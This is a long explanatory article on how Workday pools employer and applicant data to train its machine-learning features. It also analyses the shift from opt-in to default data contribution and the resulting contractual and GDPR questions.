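# How Workday uses customer data to train machine-learning models, and the privacy debate about it

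## What data Workday holds and why it began to pool it

Workday is an American company that sells cloud software in which employers keep records of staff, pay, accounts, suppliers and job applicants. It uses some of this data to train the machine-learning features in its product. When customers supply data for this purpose, Workday calls it data contribution. Customers on an older contract have to opt in, while those on a newer contract are included by default and may opt out. The privacy debate concerns that change and, more broadly, how far data about workers and applicants may be shared beyond the employer that collected it. Data contribution began in 2017, before the debate, with a service that let companies compare their staffing statistics.

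### What a tenant contains

Workday was founded in 2005, is based in Pleasanton, California, and has competitors including Oracle and SAP. Its *Form 10-K* (2026), the company's annual report to the US securities regulator, describes four main lines of software: human capital management (HCM), financial management, spend management (purchasing and expenses) and planning. HCM is the industry's term for personnel software, and covers hiring, pay, training and performance. Workday's customers include banks, hospitals, universities, retailers, manufacturers and governments.

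Each customer has its own tenant, a separate instance of Workday with its own data and settings. Workday's *Reference*, a page of the administrator guide updated in June 2026, lists the categories of tenant data that AI features can draw on. They include worker profiles, demographics, payroll results, time and absence, expense reports, supplier invoices, customer payments and the queries that staff type into the search box. A tenant used for recruiting also holds what applicants submit, and a university can keep its students' records there. An employer or prospective employer chose Workday for most of these people.

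Workday's user base has grown since 2017. In October of that year, Workday (2017) reported a customer community of more than 1,800 organisations and 26 million workers. Four years later Enterprise Times (2021), a trade publication, reported more than 55 million workers. In May 2026 Workday (2026) reported more than 80 million users under contract, and in August Workday (2026) reported more than 11,500 customer organisations, including over 65% of the Fortune 500.

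The threefold rise since 2017 is only a rough estimate, because "workers" and "users under contract" may be different measures. Also, not every customer keeps its personnel files in Workday. Workday (2026) said in February that a little over 7,000 of its customers used the core HCM or finance products, which leaves several thousand that buy something else. Applicants are harder to count, but there must be a great many of them, because Workday's Recruiting Agent, an AI tool for hiring teams, supported 14 million hiring processes in the quarter to April 2026.

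### Training a model, and whose model it is

Machine learning uses data in two ways. In training, software adjusts the numbers inside a model until its predictions fit many past examples. In inference, the trained model makes a prediction about a new case, and doing so does not have to change the model. An employer can therefore use a model on a record without allowing the record to be used for training.

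Workday's Pay Anomalies feature looks for odd results in a payroll run. Workday recommends that a customer have at least six pay periods of payroll history before switching it on, so that the model has enough data to train on. The model then checks new payroll results, so the same employee's pay can first help train the model and later be checked by it.

Models also differ in whose data they are trained on and which customers benefit. Microsoft's *Architectural approaches for AI and machine learning in multitenant solutions*, a guide for firms whose software serves many customers, describes three options. A tenant model is trained on one customer's data and used only for that customer, while a pooled model is trained on many customers' data and used for all of them. Between the two, a provider can tune a general model separately for each customer. Microsoft recommends tenant models where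 the data is sensitive, or where one customer's patterns would not help another.

Payroll fits that description, and Pay Anomalies uses what Workday calls "tenanted models". The customer must opt in to six categories of data, including current and historical payroll data and worker data, or the model will fail to build. Several finance features also require a minimum amount of data. Expense Protect, which rates the risk of expense claims, needs at least 10,000 expense report lines in the tenant, and Journal Insights, which looks for errors in accounting entries, needs 12 months of history. These minimums suggest that the finance models also learn largely from the customer's own records, although Workday does not label them as tenanted.

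On the home page, Workday recommends three "Quick Tasks" to each user, based on trends across tenants as well as activity in the user's own tenant. Activity at one company can therefore affect the tasks recommended at another. Workday doesn't describe the method, so Quick Tasks might use a pooled model, a pooled model tuned for each customer, or something simpler.

"Contribution" is a wider term than "pooling". A customer that contributes payroll data for Pay Anomalies sends it to train its own model. A customer can also contribute data that isn't used to train a model. Workday collects activity records from its Planning Agent, an AI assistant for budgeting, to monitor the system and guide manual improvements, but says it does not use them to retrain the underlying model. What a contribution means for privacy therefore depends on the feature.

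### Controller and processor

Data-protection law in the EU and the UK distinguishes controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, from processors, which handle it on a controller's instructions.

Suppose a hospital in Dublin advertises a nursing post, and a nurse applies through a careers page that runs on Workday. The hospital decides what to ask her, who reads the answers and how long to keep them, so it is the controller. Workday stores the application and shows it to the hospital's recruiters on the hospital's instructions, which makes it the processor. If the nurse wants a copy of her file or wants it erased, she asks the hospital. She has no contract with Workday and may not have noticed its name on the page.

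Suppose the nurse's application to the hospital also helped train a pooled model. (This is an illustration, not a claim that Workday trains recruiting models on applications.) The hospital may have agreed, but Workday and other employers would share the benefit, and it would be harder to say that Workday was only carrying out the hospital's instructions. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a processor that itself decides the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing and has a controller's duties towards her. Much therefore depends on what Workday's contract with the hospital permits.

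### Benchmarking, October 2017

Workday launched its first pool of customer data, Workday Benchmarking, at its annual conference on 10 October 2017. The service let companies compare themselves with others, which they cannot do from their own records alone. For example, a company may think its staff turnover of 5% is good until it learns that its competitors' turnover is 2%.

Companies could already buy such comparisons, but Workday argued that the usual reports were costly and out of date by the time they arrived. All Workday's customers ran the same version of its software, so they recorded hires and resignations in the same form. This let Workday calculate benchmarks from live transactions, while the firms that compiled the usual reports had to send out surveys. Joe Korngiebel, Workday's chief technology officer at the time, called data "the new currency", and Workday charged no extra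 fee for the service but received customers' data in exchange. SiliconANGLE's *Workday adds analytics and anonymous benchmarks to cloud ERP platform* (2017), a news report from the same day, confirms that participation was opt-in and came with the basic subscription.

Customers who chose to take part in Workday's benchmarking selected which data to contribute. De-identified data, meaning data without names and other direct identifiers, then went from each customer's tenant to a central service, where Workday combined it with other participants' data and calculated the benchmarks. Each customer received the results in its own Workday reports and could compare itself with companies of similar size or in the same industry. A technology company could see, for example, whether its share of women was typical. Other early benchmarks covered turnover, the number of staff under each manager and the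 speed of internal processes.

In a February 2018 datasheet, Workday (2018) named two of its safeguards. One was ID hashing, which replaces an identifier such as an employee number with a string of characters computed from it. The other was a minimum number of participants, which makes it harder to work out one participant's figure from the average. If only two hospitals take part and their average turnover is 12%, a hospital with 10% turnover can work out that the other's is 14%. With thirty participants, it could work out only the average of the other twenty-nine. Workday did not state the minimum in the datasheet.

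SiliconANGLE wrote that Workday "anonymized" the data, but Workday's own term was "de-identified", which is a weaker claim. A record without a name can still identify someone if it keeps enough detail, such as an unusual job title in a small office, and records with the same hashed number can still be linked to each other.

The pool was also smaller than the launch publicity might suggest. The 1,800 organisations and 26 million workers were Workday's whole customer base, not just the participants. Two years later Alight, a consultancy, reported that Benchmarking had data from over 600 companies in more than 70 countries. Unless Workday had lost customers, at most about a third of them had joined. According to its current product page, Workday's *Benchmarking*, the company still offers benchmarks in exchange for de-identified data. Customers can opt in by category and subcategory and leave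 out particular countries. The benchmarks now cover pay, among other subjects.

### From benchmarks to Skills Cloud

Workday applied the same arrangement to machine learning a year later. On 2 October 2018 it released Skills Cloud, a common vocabulary of job skills (Workday, 2018). People describe the same skill in different ways, and Paul Foley, who ran personnel systems at Babson College, gave the example of "Microsoft Word", "MS Word" and "Word", which a computer may count as three skills. Workday found that a common skill could have more than 20 synonyms. It used its own data, public sources and data that customers had contributed to train software that reduced a million skills, as users had typed them, to 55,000 verified ones. The software also learned which skills are related, such as "patient management" and "urgent care" in nursing.

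Skills data is well suited to pooling. One employer's records contain too few variants of each skill's name for a model to learn which ones mean the same thing, and a vocabulary is more useful when everyone shares it.

Workday described the terms in almost the same words as it had for Benchmarking. Once a customer chose to participate, Workday would de-identify the customer's contributed data and add it to "a secure, aggregated dataset". Cristina Goldt, a Workday vice president, said in TechTarget's *At Workday Rising, skills ontology feature for customers unveiled* that some organisations would not share certain skills because they considered them a competitive advantage, a concern that had little to do with employees' privacy. By September 2021, according to Enterprise Times, a thousand customers were using Skills Cloud.

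Skills Cloud and Benchmarking both belonged to a programme called Innovation Services. Alight wrote in 2019 that a customer signed one umbrella agreement and then chose which services to turn on. Not every service took data out of the tenant; one, called Public Data, delivered US census figures to the customer. The programme became how customers got Workday's machine learning. Andy Cannon, the company's deputy general counsel, later recalled in Workday's *Putting Customers First in AI Transformation* that AI had required a separate contract and was "kind of an add-on".

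In a 2019 blog post, Workday said that it wanted machine learning in everything it did. It said its customers' data suited this purpose because the data was well structured and each completed transaction recorded a decision that somebody had made. Training a model usually requires examples labelled with the right answer, and people often have to add the labels by hand. An accountant who assigns an invoice to a cost centre in Workday creates such a label as part of their ordinary work.

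### Why training raises different questions

Workday thus used one form of consent for two rather different activities. A benchmark is a number, such as the median turnover of mid-sized retailers. Customers can see it, and Workday can withhold it when too few companies have contributed data. The main privacy risk is that somebody will trace the figure back to a company or a person, and requiring a minimum number of participants directly addresses that risk.

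A trained model is harder to inspect than a benchmark. It is trained on individual records so that it can learn how details are connected, such as which skills occur together in one person's profile. What it learns is stored in a large set of internal numbers, and nobody can check each of them against a minimum number of participants. Some models can reproduce parts of their training data, so Microsoft advises providers to treat a model as about as sensitive as the raw data behind it. Withdrawing data is also harder. If a company leaves a benchmark, the next calculation can omit its data, but a model keeps what it has learned from a record after the record is gone, until someone retrains or replaces the model.

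Models also affect individual employees in ways that benchmarks seldom do, for example by helping to fill in their personnel files. Kylie Riley, who managed Workday at the clothing company Patagonia, said in the 2019 post that staff had entered only about 28% of the skills data the company wanted, and that machine learning had raised the figure to 73%. Riley did not say how much of the increase came from employees accepting suggestions and how much from the software's own inferences.

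The risk varies greatly between models. A list of synonyms for "web design" reveals almost nothing about any designer, and in that respect Skills Cloud is closer to a benchmark than to a model that ranks people. Pay Anomalies learns from far more sensitive records, but as a tenant model it does not carry them to other companies. A pooled model calls for the most care when it learns from detailed records about people and then helps make decisions about other people.

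Microsoft also tells providers to make sure that their tenants, which are companies, understand and agree before their data trains a shared model. Workday's opt-in worked the same way from the beginning, with the employer agreeing and choosing the categories. The employer still decided after Workday reversed the default for customers on its newer contract. According to *Concept*, another page of Workday's administrator guide, the customer's administrators control the settings, and employees and applicants have no setting of their own.

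## How a customer's data reaches the models: from opt-in to on by default

### Opting in under the older agreement

A customer on the older agreement (MSA) contributes no data until it takes several steps. It first signs the Innovation Services Addendum (ISA). It then chooses services "by actively enabling" them in its own tenant, according to the copy of the addendum on Law Insider, a contract database. Most of the services cost nothing extra.

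Workday's *Enable Innovation Services Feature and AI Data Contributions for MSA Customers* describes the rest of the process, which happens on two screens. An administrator ticks the feature the company wants, then the categories of data it is willing to contribute. One feature, for example, suggests a cost centre, location or pay plan when a manager moves an employee to a new job. It uses worker profiles, records of past staffing changes and two kinds of data about how the company is organised. According to *Steps*, Workday's set-up instructions for this feature, the data then takes about two weeks to process before suggestions appear.

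The second screen lets a customer withhold some data and still use the feature. Talent Marketplace, which recommends internal jobs and projects to employees, can draw on seven categories of data, including demographics. Workday lists only two as required, worker profiles and data from the marketplace itself. A company on the older agreement can therefore leave the demographics box empty, though its recommendations may be poorer.

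The original service for Skills Cloud, Workday's shared vocabulary of job skills, required customers to contribute at least one category of data. According to Workday's *Setup Considerations*, a newer service lets customers use Skills Cloud without contributing any data, so they can use what Workday learned from other companies' data.

Before the default changed, Workday's chief technology officer, Jim Stratton, said in Techzine's *Workday opts for business-safe AI* (2023) that companies that did not activate AI could not have Talent Optimization and some other products, because those products depended completely on AI.

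### The universal agreement

Under the universal agreement (UMSA), customers contribute data by default instead of opting in. In a November 2026 page of its administrator guide, Workday tells customers that it "automatically enables data contributions" for AI features in the products they have bought, and that it may use the data to "train or enhance" those features. An administrator who wants the job-change suggestions does not need to go through the opt-in screens.

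Workday announced the agreement in an undated podcast, but its contracts suggest that the agreement dates from early 2024. The earliest service-level terms of the universal framework in Workday's *Legal Contracts*, an archive of superseded terms, took effect on 12 February 2024. They are numbered 24.2, which matches the year and month, so the oldest archived versions of the agreement itself, 24.3 and 24.6, probably date from March and June of that year. By November 2024, the County of Davidson had an order form under version 24.6, according to Law Insider's *Common Contracts*.

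Workday does not appear to have published how many customers have moved to the universal agreement. Some presumably have not, since Workday still maintains instructions for both agreements. According to the consultancy Redress Compliance, they have had an incentive to move since 30 May 2026. Existing customers that sign the updated universal agreement receive free credits, which pay for work by AI agents, and any generally available agents that go with products they already own.

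Customers on the universal agreement control contribution from a single screen, Data Contribution for Workday AI. It has a box labelled "Disallow Data Contribution" for each feature and each product line, and a list of countries to exclude for each feature. As Workday describes it, the screen has no box for withholding a single category of data. The company that withheld demographics from Talent Marketplace under the ISA would therefore seem to have to contribute either everything the feature uses or nothing. Workday says it groups data by feature so that customers share only what each feature needs.

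It is also unclear to what extent customers' earlier choices carry over to the new agreement. Workday's *Transitioning from Innovation Services Addendum (ISA) to the Universal Main Subscription Agreement* advises customers to check that the "default settings meet your organization's needs", but does not promise that a refusal under the ISA will still apply. The old permission to manage Innovation Services also disappears, and customers have to give the right staff access to the new screen. Workday does not explain whether disallowing a whole product line also covers features it adds later.

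Some of Workday's "Enhanced Features" don't appear on the screen, and customers have to file a support request to opt out of contributing data for them. The public instructions don't name these features. Workday's *Universal Main Subscription Agreement* (2025), signed by the City of Chandler, Arizona, leaves the definition of Enhanced Features to separate Product Terms. Workday can update those terms 30 days after publishing a change, as long as the change doesn't materially weaken their security and privacy commitments. An administrator who has ticked every box on the screen therefore can't be sure that all contributions have stopped.

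### From release to deletion

Suppose a hotel chain on the universal agreement has bought Workday's HCM software, and Workday releases a new HCM feature on 1 March. On 30 January, 30 days before the release, Workday notifies the people at the chain who receive its notices about AI features. On 1 March it notifies them again and adds the feature to the contribution screen. The chain could disallow contribution that day, but nobody does, and on 15 March, 14 days after the release, Workday starts extracting data from the tenant.

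In June the chain's privacy officer comes across the feature, and on 20 June has an administrator tick the box. Workday stops collecting data, after 97 days of doing so, and deletes the past contributions within 30 days, by 20 July. It may have held the oldest data for a little over four months by the time it deletes it.

The chain gets the January and March notices only if it has arranged to. According to Workday's *Steps*, the instructions for setting up notifications, an administrator has to give a group of staff access to them, activate the change and check that the settings include email. If nobody has done this, the chain gets no notice, and extraction still begins on 15 March. Andy Cannon, Workday's deputy general counsel, said on the podcast that some competitors expect customers to keep checking a website for changes. Notices inside the product are a real improvement on that for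 customers who have turned them on.

The 14-day pause applies to new features. When Workday changes the data fields that existing features use, it reports the changes in weekly notices but does not promise a pause before it collects a new field. The contribution screen has a button for viewing upcoming changes.

The timing differs for new Workday customers. Their options appear on the screen within 24 hours of the agreement taking effect. The 14 days that Workday mentions in this case are how long the first data extraction takes before the AI features work, and Workday describes no review period before the extraction. An employer that wants to contribute no data from the start should probably opt out before it loads its staff records.

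Customers converting from the older agreement get more warning. They can open the new screen during the conversion and set their preferences before extraction starts, and a banner on the screen shows the progress of the 14-day wait. Features they already use keep running, using data Workday extracted under the older agreement for up to 14 days while the new extracts take effect.

### What a customer loses by refusing

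The consequences of refusing to share data depend on the feature. Time Anomaly, which flags unusual entries in workers' timesheets, requires four categories of data: time-tracking settings, worker data, past schedules, and time and absence records. A company that withholds any of the four can't use the feature. Each week Workday updates the training data with all workers' time entries and time off.

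Opting out has less effect on training-course recommendations. One panel suggests courses based on the skills an employee wants to develop, and if the company withholds its learning data, Workday substitutes a version without machine learning. Opting out is more disruptive for Pay Anomalies, the payroll checker. Workday advises customers not to opt out once they have looked at its predictions, because doing so disables the feature and causes "data synchronization issues".

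A customer can use Skills Cloud without contributing data, but cannot disable it once it is enabled. Workday replaces the customer's own skill entries with the standard ones wherever the two match or are synonyms, and this cannot be undone.

Customers can exclude some kinds of data by country instead of withholding them everywhere. A multinational might, for example, want a feature but prefer to keep its German staff out of the training data. In Talent Marketplace, however, Workday does not offer country exclusion for job requisitions, the internal requests to fill a post, or for the marketplace's own data. Requisitions may reveal little about any individual, but Career Hub, a career-planning tool, requires talent profiles, which describe individual employees. Workday does not let customers exclude those by country either, so a multinational that wants to keep its German talent profiles out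 apparently has to stop contributing data for Career Hub everywhere.

### Training and monitoring

Workday uses the label "Disallow Data Contribution" for more than training data. Its agents, which use large language models to answer questions and carry out tasks, produce records of each step they take, called traces. Planning Agent, the budgeting assistant mentioned earlier, has a box with this label for its traces, even though Workday says it does not train the underlying model on them. Ticking the box may make it harder for Workday to investigate strange answers.

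*Self-Service Agent*, an unofficial copy of an AI Fact Sheet, describes a similar arrangement for another agent. Workday de-identifies the traces that customers contribute, reviews them "biweekly" and uses them to make the product more reliable. It does not train models on these traces or retrain the agent's models on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of its answers. Workday also extracts the customer's help articles every day except Saturday, presumably so that the agent's answers reflect current company policy.

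Agent traces might contain whatever an employee typed, so they still raise privacy questions, namely who reads the data and how well Workday removes names from it.

Workday also promises, on its page about responsible AI, never to share customer data to train other companies' public models. This promise does not prevent Workday from using the data to train its own models.

### Whether deletion reaches a trained model

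When a customer opts out, Workday deletes the data that customer contributed. Workday does not say in the public pages of its administrator guide whether it also retrains the models that learned from that data. Deleting the data alone does not remove what a model learned from it, which remains until someone retrains or replaces the model.

The answer may be in the AI Fact Sheets. Cannon said in the podcast that every AI feature has one, which covers the training data and the techniques Workday uses to protect privacy. But Workday keeps them on a website for customers. *Workday's AI Features as of February 2025*, a personal blog post that copies many of the feature descriptions, lists a typical sheet's contents as an overview, set-up instructions, a description of the model, its limitations and a summary on responsible AI. The copied descriptions do not mention deletion. The copied sheet for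 Self-Service Agent doesn't help much either, because Workday does not train on that agent's traces.

For some features the gap may matter little. Workday updates Time Anomaly's training data every week, and if it also rebuilds the model from the current data, the records of a customer no longer in that data would soon drop out of the model. Workday doesn't say what happens to the old model, however. Pay Anomalies is a tenant model, so anything that remained in it would not serve other companies. Pooled models are more difficult, because Workday would have to retrain a model that thousands of other customers use or wait for its next version. It has given no deadline for either.

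De-identification would reduce the harm if something did remain. Workday promised it for Skills Cloud in 2018, but the promise does not appear in its current instructions on contributing data under the universal agreement, though it may be in the contract or the Fact Sheets. Techzine reported in 2023 that Workday applied "a principle of data segregation", including to companies that shared data to improve the tools. The phrase usually means keeping each customer's data separate, but the article does not explain how that works once a single model has been trained on many customers' data.

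Damian Leach, Workday's technology chief for Asia Pacific and Japan, was more specific in The Nation's *AI will not replace workers, says Workday's tech chief*. The interview is undated but probably took place in 2022 or 2023, because Leach spoke of 60 million employees on the platform, slightly more than the 55 million Enterprise Times reported in 2021. He said Workday used federated machine learning, which let customers choose what to share while benefiting from global models. In federated learning, as engineers normally use the term, the raw data stays where it is, and each site trains a copy of the model on its own records. The site sends only the changes to the model's internal numbers to a central server, which combines them with those from other sites.

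Leach's remark is hard to reconcile with the administrator guide. There, Workday describes extracting data from tenants and asks customers to choose the region where it will host the data for machine learning. For the job-change feature, the default is the United States. Leach may have been speaking loosely, or describing a method that Workday uses for only some features. Without a technical description, his remark is weak evidence that personnel records stay inside the tenant.

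### The argument about the default

Workday's case for the change is mainly about convenience. Cannon said that customers who wanted AI immediately disliked going through a separate process to get it. At the time, Workday had 50 AI features on general release and another 25 generative ones on the way. Ticking a box for each would be tedious and of little benefit to a customer that had already decided to use AI. Cannon called the new screen a "one-stop shop" and pointed to the notices. He said customers that weren't ready could "just turn off the data contribution".

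All of this helps customers that pay attention, but the objection concerns those that don't, because a default treats silence as agreement. A company that did nothing under the ISA contributed no data, whereas under the universal agreement it contributes data for every feature it has bought that uses customer data. The company did sign the agreement, and large employers have lawyers who read contracts. But Workday keeps releasing features after the signing, and the company's consent to those consists largely of not objecting within 14 days.

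Customers that refuse to contribute data can also lose access to features. This is hard to avoid for a tenant model, since software can't learn what is normal in a company's payroll without seeing the payroll. It is harder to justify for a pooled model, which would work almost as well without any one customer's records. Workday can offer a pooled feature to companies that contribute nothing, as it does with Skills Cloud. If it requires contributions for other pooled features, the reason may be technical, but it may also be that too few companies would contribute if they could have the feature anyway.

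Few people seem to have publicly raised these objections to Workday's default in particular. The closest example is a general comment by the faculty senate at the University of California, Riverside. In criticising a report on AI, the senate warned of "vendor-driven defaults" in university software and argued that choice exists mostly in theory once AI features become part of the infrastructure.

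Maria Rocha (2025), who runs a petition to regulate AI in hiring software, objects to the older arrangement. She wrote in *THE ISA* that applicants' and employees' data went to Workday's hiring models without their consent. Her evidence is the list of data types in Workday's data processing exhibit, which shows what Workday may handle but not that any of it trained a model. Her point about consent is stronger, because both agreements leave the decision to the employer. A return to opt-in would not give applicants any say.

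Customers have published little about what they chose, and no union or works council appears to have published a position on data contribution. Washington State University, which has published one of the few accounts, tells employees in its *AI Guidance for HCM & Finance Activities* that Workday's AI tools learn from the university's "own confidential institutional data". It says they are free to opt in or out of AI tools, although nobody can disable Workday Assistant, the built-in chatbot. This choice applies to using the tools. The university also runs Expense Protect, which automatically rates every expense claim, and it mentions no way for employees to keep a claim out of the training data. It also doesn't say which agreement it has signed or whether it has disallowed any contribution.

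Some institutions prefer to settle the question by contract. Elon University (2025) forbids its service providers to use its information to train, develop or enhance any AI model. A university with such a rule would struggle to write it into the universal agreement, because Workday's *THE UNIVERSAL FRAMEWORK* rules out adding individual customers' privacy terms. The university would instead have to tick the boxes, file support requests for the Enhanced Features that the screen leaves out, and probably check again each time Workday released something new.

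## What the contracts allow and how EU data is protected

### Whether providing the service includes training

The universal agreement has no clause on training models. One sentence, in clause 3(a), covers Workday's use of Customer Content (the data that a customer or its authorised parties submit) and allows it only to provide the Service. The version for Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Mexico and Workday's September 2025 contract with the City of Chandler have almost the same wording. The definitions in clause 11 determine whether that sentence permits training.

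Clause 11 defines the Service as the application a customer subscribes to, plus "Improvements", which include updates, bug fixes and enhancements. Enhancements include Enhanced Features. On a broad reading, improving the product is therefore part of providing it, and Workday can't provide a feature that learns from data without training it. The definition also refers to the Documentation, the administrator guide in which Workday reserves the right to train on contributed data. A customer that signs has arguably agreed to the Service as the guide describes it.

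A customer's lawyer could reply that providing an improvement is different from developing it. Clause 11 defines Improvements as changes that Workday has developed and made generally available, so a change still in development is not yet an Improvement. The lawyer could also cite clause 3(c), which gives Workday a perpetual, irrevocable licence to incorporate customers' suggestions and feedback into its services. Workday takes no such licence over Customer Content, although the effects of training on that content can persist in a model for years.

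Workday's older *Master Subscription Agreement* offers some support for each side. It allowed Workday to use customer data to provide the service, deal with technical problems, "verify Service Improvements" and follow the customer's instructions. In the universal agreement, verification and troubleshooting have moved into the definition of Improvements, which suggests that "the Service" now includes some of the work behind the product. But verifying an improvement means checking that it works, and the drafters did not add developing it. Law Insider also has a variant of clause 3(a), found in five contracts, that lets Workday use content to provide the Service "(including Improvements)". Those words change little if the Service already includes Improvements.

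The Product Terms could settle the matter, because they form part of the order form, which prevails if it conflicts with the main agreement. Workday says they apply only to the products a customer is entitled to use, so the answer may differ by product. Law Insider's *Enhanced Features definition* reproduces several sentences that appear to come from them. Under one, the customer "can manage Workday's use of Customer Content" for Enhanced Features in Financial Management, as the Documentation further describes, and a matching sentence covers Analytics & Reporting. Workday evidently expects to use customers' content for these features, though "use" could mean running a feature as well as training it. Workday is more explicit in the administrator guide, where the opt-out by support request covers data contributed "for training and improvement".

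Together, these documents favour the wide reading, at least for Enhanced Features. Under that reading, however, the permission depends largely on the administrator guide, which Workday can rewrite. Changes to the Product Terms are subject to a 30-day delay and a privacy safeguard, but Clause 11 does not extend these protections to changes in the guide.

No court appears to have ruled on the question, and the answer could vary by country. Irish law governs the European version by default, but a customer with its registered office in Germany contracts under German law. German courts interpret unclear standard terms against the party that wrote them, which would help the customer.

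### What the employer takes on

Under clause 2, the employer, as the customer, has "sole responsibility" for the legality of its content and must obtain all the consents and rights it needs to use the Service. If the Service includes training, these include any rights that training requires. Workday therefore relies on the employer to have met these legal requirements before any data leaves the tenant.

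Under clause 7.2, European customers must also defend Workday against third-party claims arising from Customer Content and cover its losses, and the agreement's cap on liability does not apply. If an employee sued Workday over contributed data, Workday could try to make the employer pay. Workday's contract with Chandler leaves clause 7.2 blank.

The Chandler contract also lacks clause 5.4, on AI systems. In the European version of that clause, Workday agrees to develop such systems in line with its legal obligations, for example under the EU's AI Act. The customer owns the outputs, meaning the predictions and recommendations that appear in its own tenant, but not the model that produced them, which presumably belongs to Workday under clause 3(b) as part of the Service. The customer may also ask for AI Fact Sheets, but only those Workday creates "in the ordinary course of business operations".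 A customer therefore can't use this clause to demand a new document explaining whether Workday retrains a model after an opt-out.

Employees and applicants are not parties to the agreement, and clause 10.1 rules out third-party beneficiaries. The nurse who applied to the Dublin hospital can't sue under the contract, even if Workday breaks a promise it makes there about her data. She has to rely on data-protection law and on the documents that govern transfers abroad.

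### The employer's legal basis

Article 6 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a controller to have one of six legal bases for each purpose it uses personal data for. An employer with a legal basis for running payroll does not automatically have one for contributing payroll records to train a model.

Consent is a poor legal basis for training models on employee data. It must be freely given, and regulators doubt that staff can freely refuse their employer. Staff must also be able to withdraw consent, and Workday's software has no setting for this. Most employers also can't argue that training models is necessary for the employment contract. A hospital needs a nurse's bank details to pay her, but it can employ her without helping to build a model for other employers.

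Private employers are left with legitimate interests, the basis that the European Data Protection Board examined in its Opinion 28/2024. The Board brings together the EU's national regulators, and adopted the opinion in December 2024 at the request of the Irish one. It accepted that legitimate interests can justify developing an AI model, provided the controller passes three tests:

- The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real.
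- The processing must be necessary, with no less intrusive way to achieve the same end.
- The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override it.

The last test depends partly on what people can reasonably expect. Employees would probably expect their employer to check the payroll for mistakes, so the case for Pay Anomalies is fairly good. They are less likely to expect their career histories to be used to improve recommendations at other companies. An employer that contributes data to a pooled model would have to tell its staff about this and show why de-identified or synthetic data would not be enough.

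Public bodies can't rely on legitimate interests when performing their public tasks, so a state university or city council in the EU would usually need a basis in law. For any employer, Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using sensitive data unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions. Workday's *Binding Corporate Rules*, its internal rules for moving personal data between countries, acknowledge that customers' records may include such data, including ethnicity, religious beliefs, disability and trade union membership. The Board left sensitive data out of its opinion.

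In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposal would state that legitimate interests can cover developing and operating AI, and would give people an unconditional right to object. It would also create a limited exception for sensitive data that remains in a training set despite efforts to remove it. The amendments will not be binding unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt them. The right to object could matter more to Workday's users than the rest of the package, because only their employer can currently turn off data contribution.

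### Whether Workday stays a processor

To remain a processor, Workday must act on the employer's instructions. Training a model on one employer's data for that employer's own use easily meets this requirement, because the employer wants its payroll checked. Whether training a model on many employers' combined data also meets it depends on who actually decided to build the model.

Workday could argue that each customer instructs it to de-identify certain data and use it to train a feature that benefits the customer. This argument is stronger under the older agreement, where switching on a service looks like an instruction, than under the universal agreement, where the customer only signs and then does not object to later features.

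The opposing argument is that Workday chooses the purpose of the training. It decides which model to build, which data fields to extract and when to retrain, and it offers the finished model to other customers. A single employer can take its data out but can't direct the project. On this view, Workday would be a controller for the training and would need its own legal basis.

The French regulator, the CNIL, published guidance on this kind of reuse in January 2022. A processor that wants to reuse a client's data for its own purposes needs the client's written permission, and becomes the controller for that reuse. The client can't give blanket permission. Before agreeing to each specific reuse, it must check that the new purpose is compatible with the one for which it collected the data. The CNIL thought that improving a cloud service could pass this check, with suitable safeguards.

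Its approach therefore could allow pooled training, but makes it hard to defend including customers' data by default. An employer that has never looked at a new feature can hardly have assessed whether training the feature on its staff's records is compatible with the reason it holds them. The notices and the 14-day pause give employers time to assess this, but the process does not require them to.

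Workday's documents are based on the assumption that it remains a processor. Under clause 5.2 of the universal agreement, Workday processes personal data only in accordance with the Data Processing Exhibit. Workday has one version of the exhibit for customers in the US and Australia and another for everyone else. According to Workday, the exhibit protects customers where the company acts as a processor. If a regulator decided that Workday was a controller for pooled training, customers could argue that the training broke clause 5.2, because the exhibit was written for a processor.

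The binding corporate rules suggest the same. In them, Workday writes that it "does not select or control the customers' data or Processing" and works for the customer's benefit. The rules cover storing data, operating and maintaining the service, and carrying out each customer's instructions. They do not mention training models. Workday could call training part of maintaining the service, but the description fits hosting customers' records better than learning from them.

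### Whether the model holds personal data

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so whether it covers a trained model depends on whether the model is anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board said that models are not always anonymous. A developer has to show that the risk of someone extracting training data about individuals from the model is insignificant, and so is the risk of the model revealing such data in response to queries. The assessment has to cover all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data, and regulators will want to see it documented.

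Skills Cloud's list of synonyms would probably pass. A model trained on whole career histories would need closer testing, because it might reproduce an unusual sequence of jobs that identifies one person. Workday may have done this testing, and the Fact Sheets would be a natural place to report the results.

De-identifying the data before training does not necessarily make it anonymous. In September 2025 the EU Court of Justice held in European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone who receives it. Much depends on whether the recipient can realistically identify the people. The ruling would be most useful to an outside company that received records without the key linking them to people. Workday also hosts the tenants the records came from, so it would need to show that technical and organisational barriers prevent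 it from matching the de-identified records to the originals. The Commission's Digital Omnibus would add a similar test to the GDPR's definition of personal data. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the Supervisor urged legislators to reject that change.

The answer also affects employers that contribute no data. If a developer trained a model unlawfully and the model still holds personal data, the Board expects a company that deploys it to check appropriately how it was developed. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation, although the original training remains unlawful. An employer that has opted out but still uses a pooled feature therefore has a reason to ask Workday how it trained the model.

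### Sending the data outside the EU

The GDPR sets extra conditions for sending personal data outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which comprises the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. These conditions matter for Workday because at least one of its AI features hosts data in the United States by default. Workday has three legal tools for such transfers, and an assessment of foreign law supports some of them.

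Binding corporate rules let a group of companies move data between its members in different countries. Workday's rules cover data it handles as a processor, and they bind group companies in countries including Ireland and India. They apply to a customer's data only if the customer's contract incorporates them. If the contract also includes standard contractual clauses, the binding corporate rules take precedence.

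The rules give individuals many of the rights that clause 10.1 denies them. A person whose data the rules cover can directly enforce the duty of the Workday companies involved to follow the employer's instructions. She can claim compensation for distress as well as material harm, and can sue where she lives. Workday Limited, in Dublin, accepts liability for breaches by group companies and external subcontractors outside the EEA. It also has the burden of proving that they were not responsible.

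This right is less useful if the employer agreed to the training. A nurse could complain if Workday ignored her hospital's instructions, but if the hospital had validly instructed Workday to train the model, she would have to challenge the hospital's decision instead.

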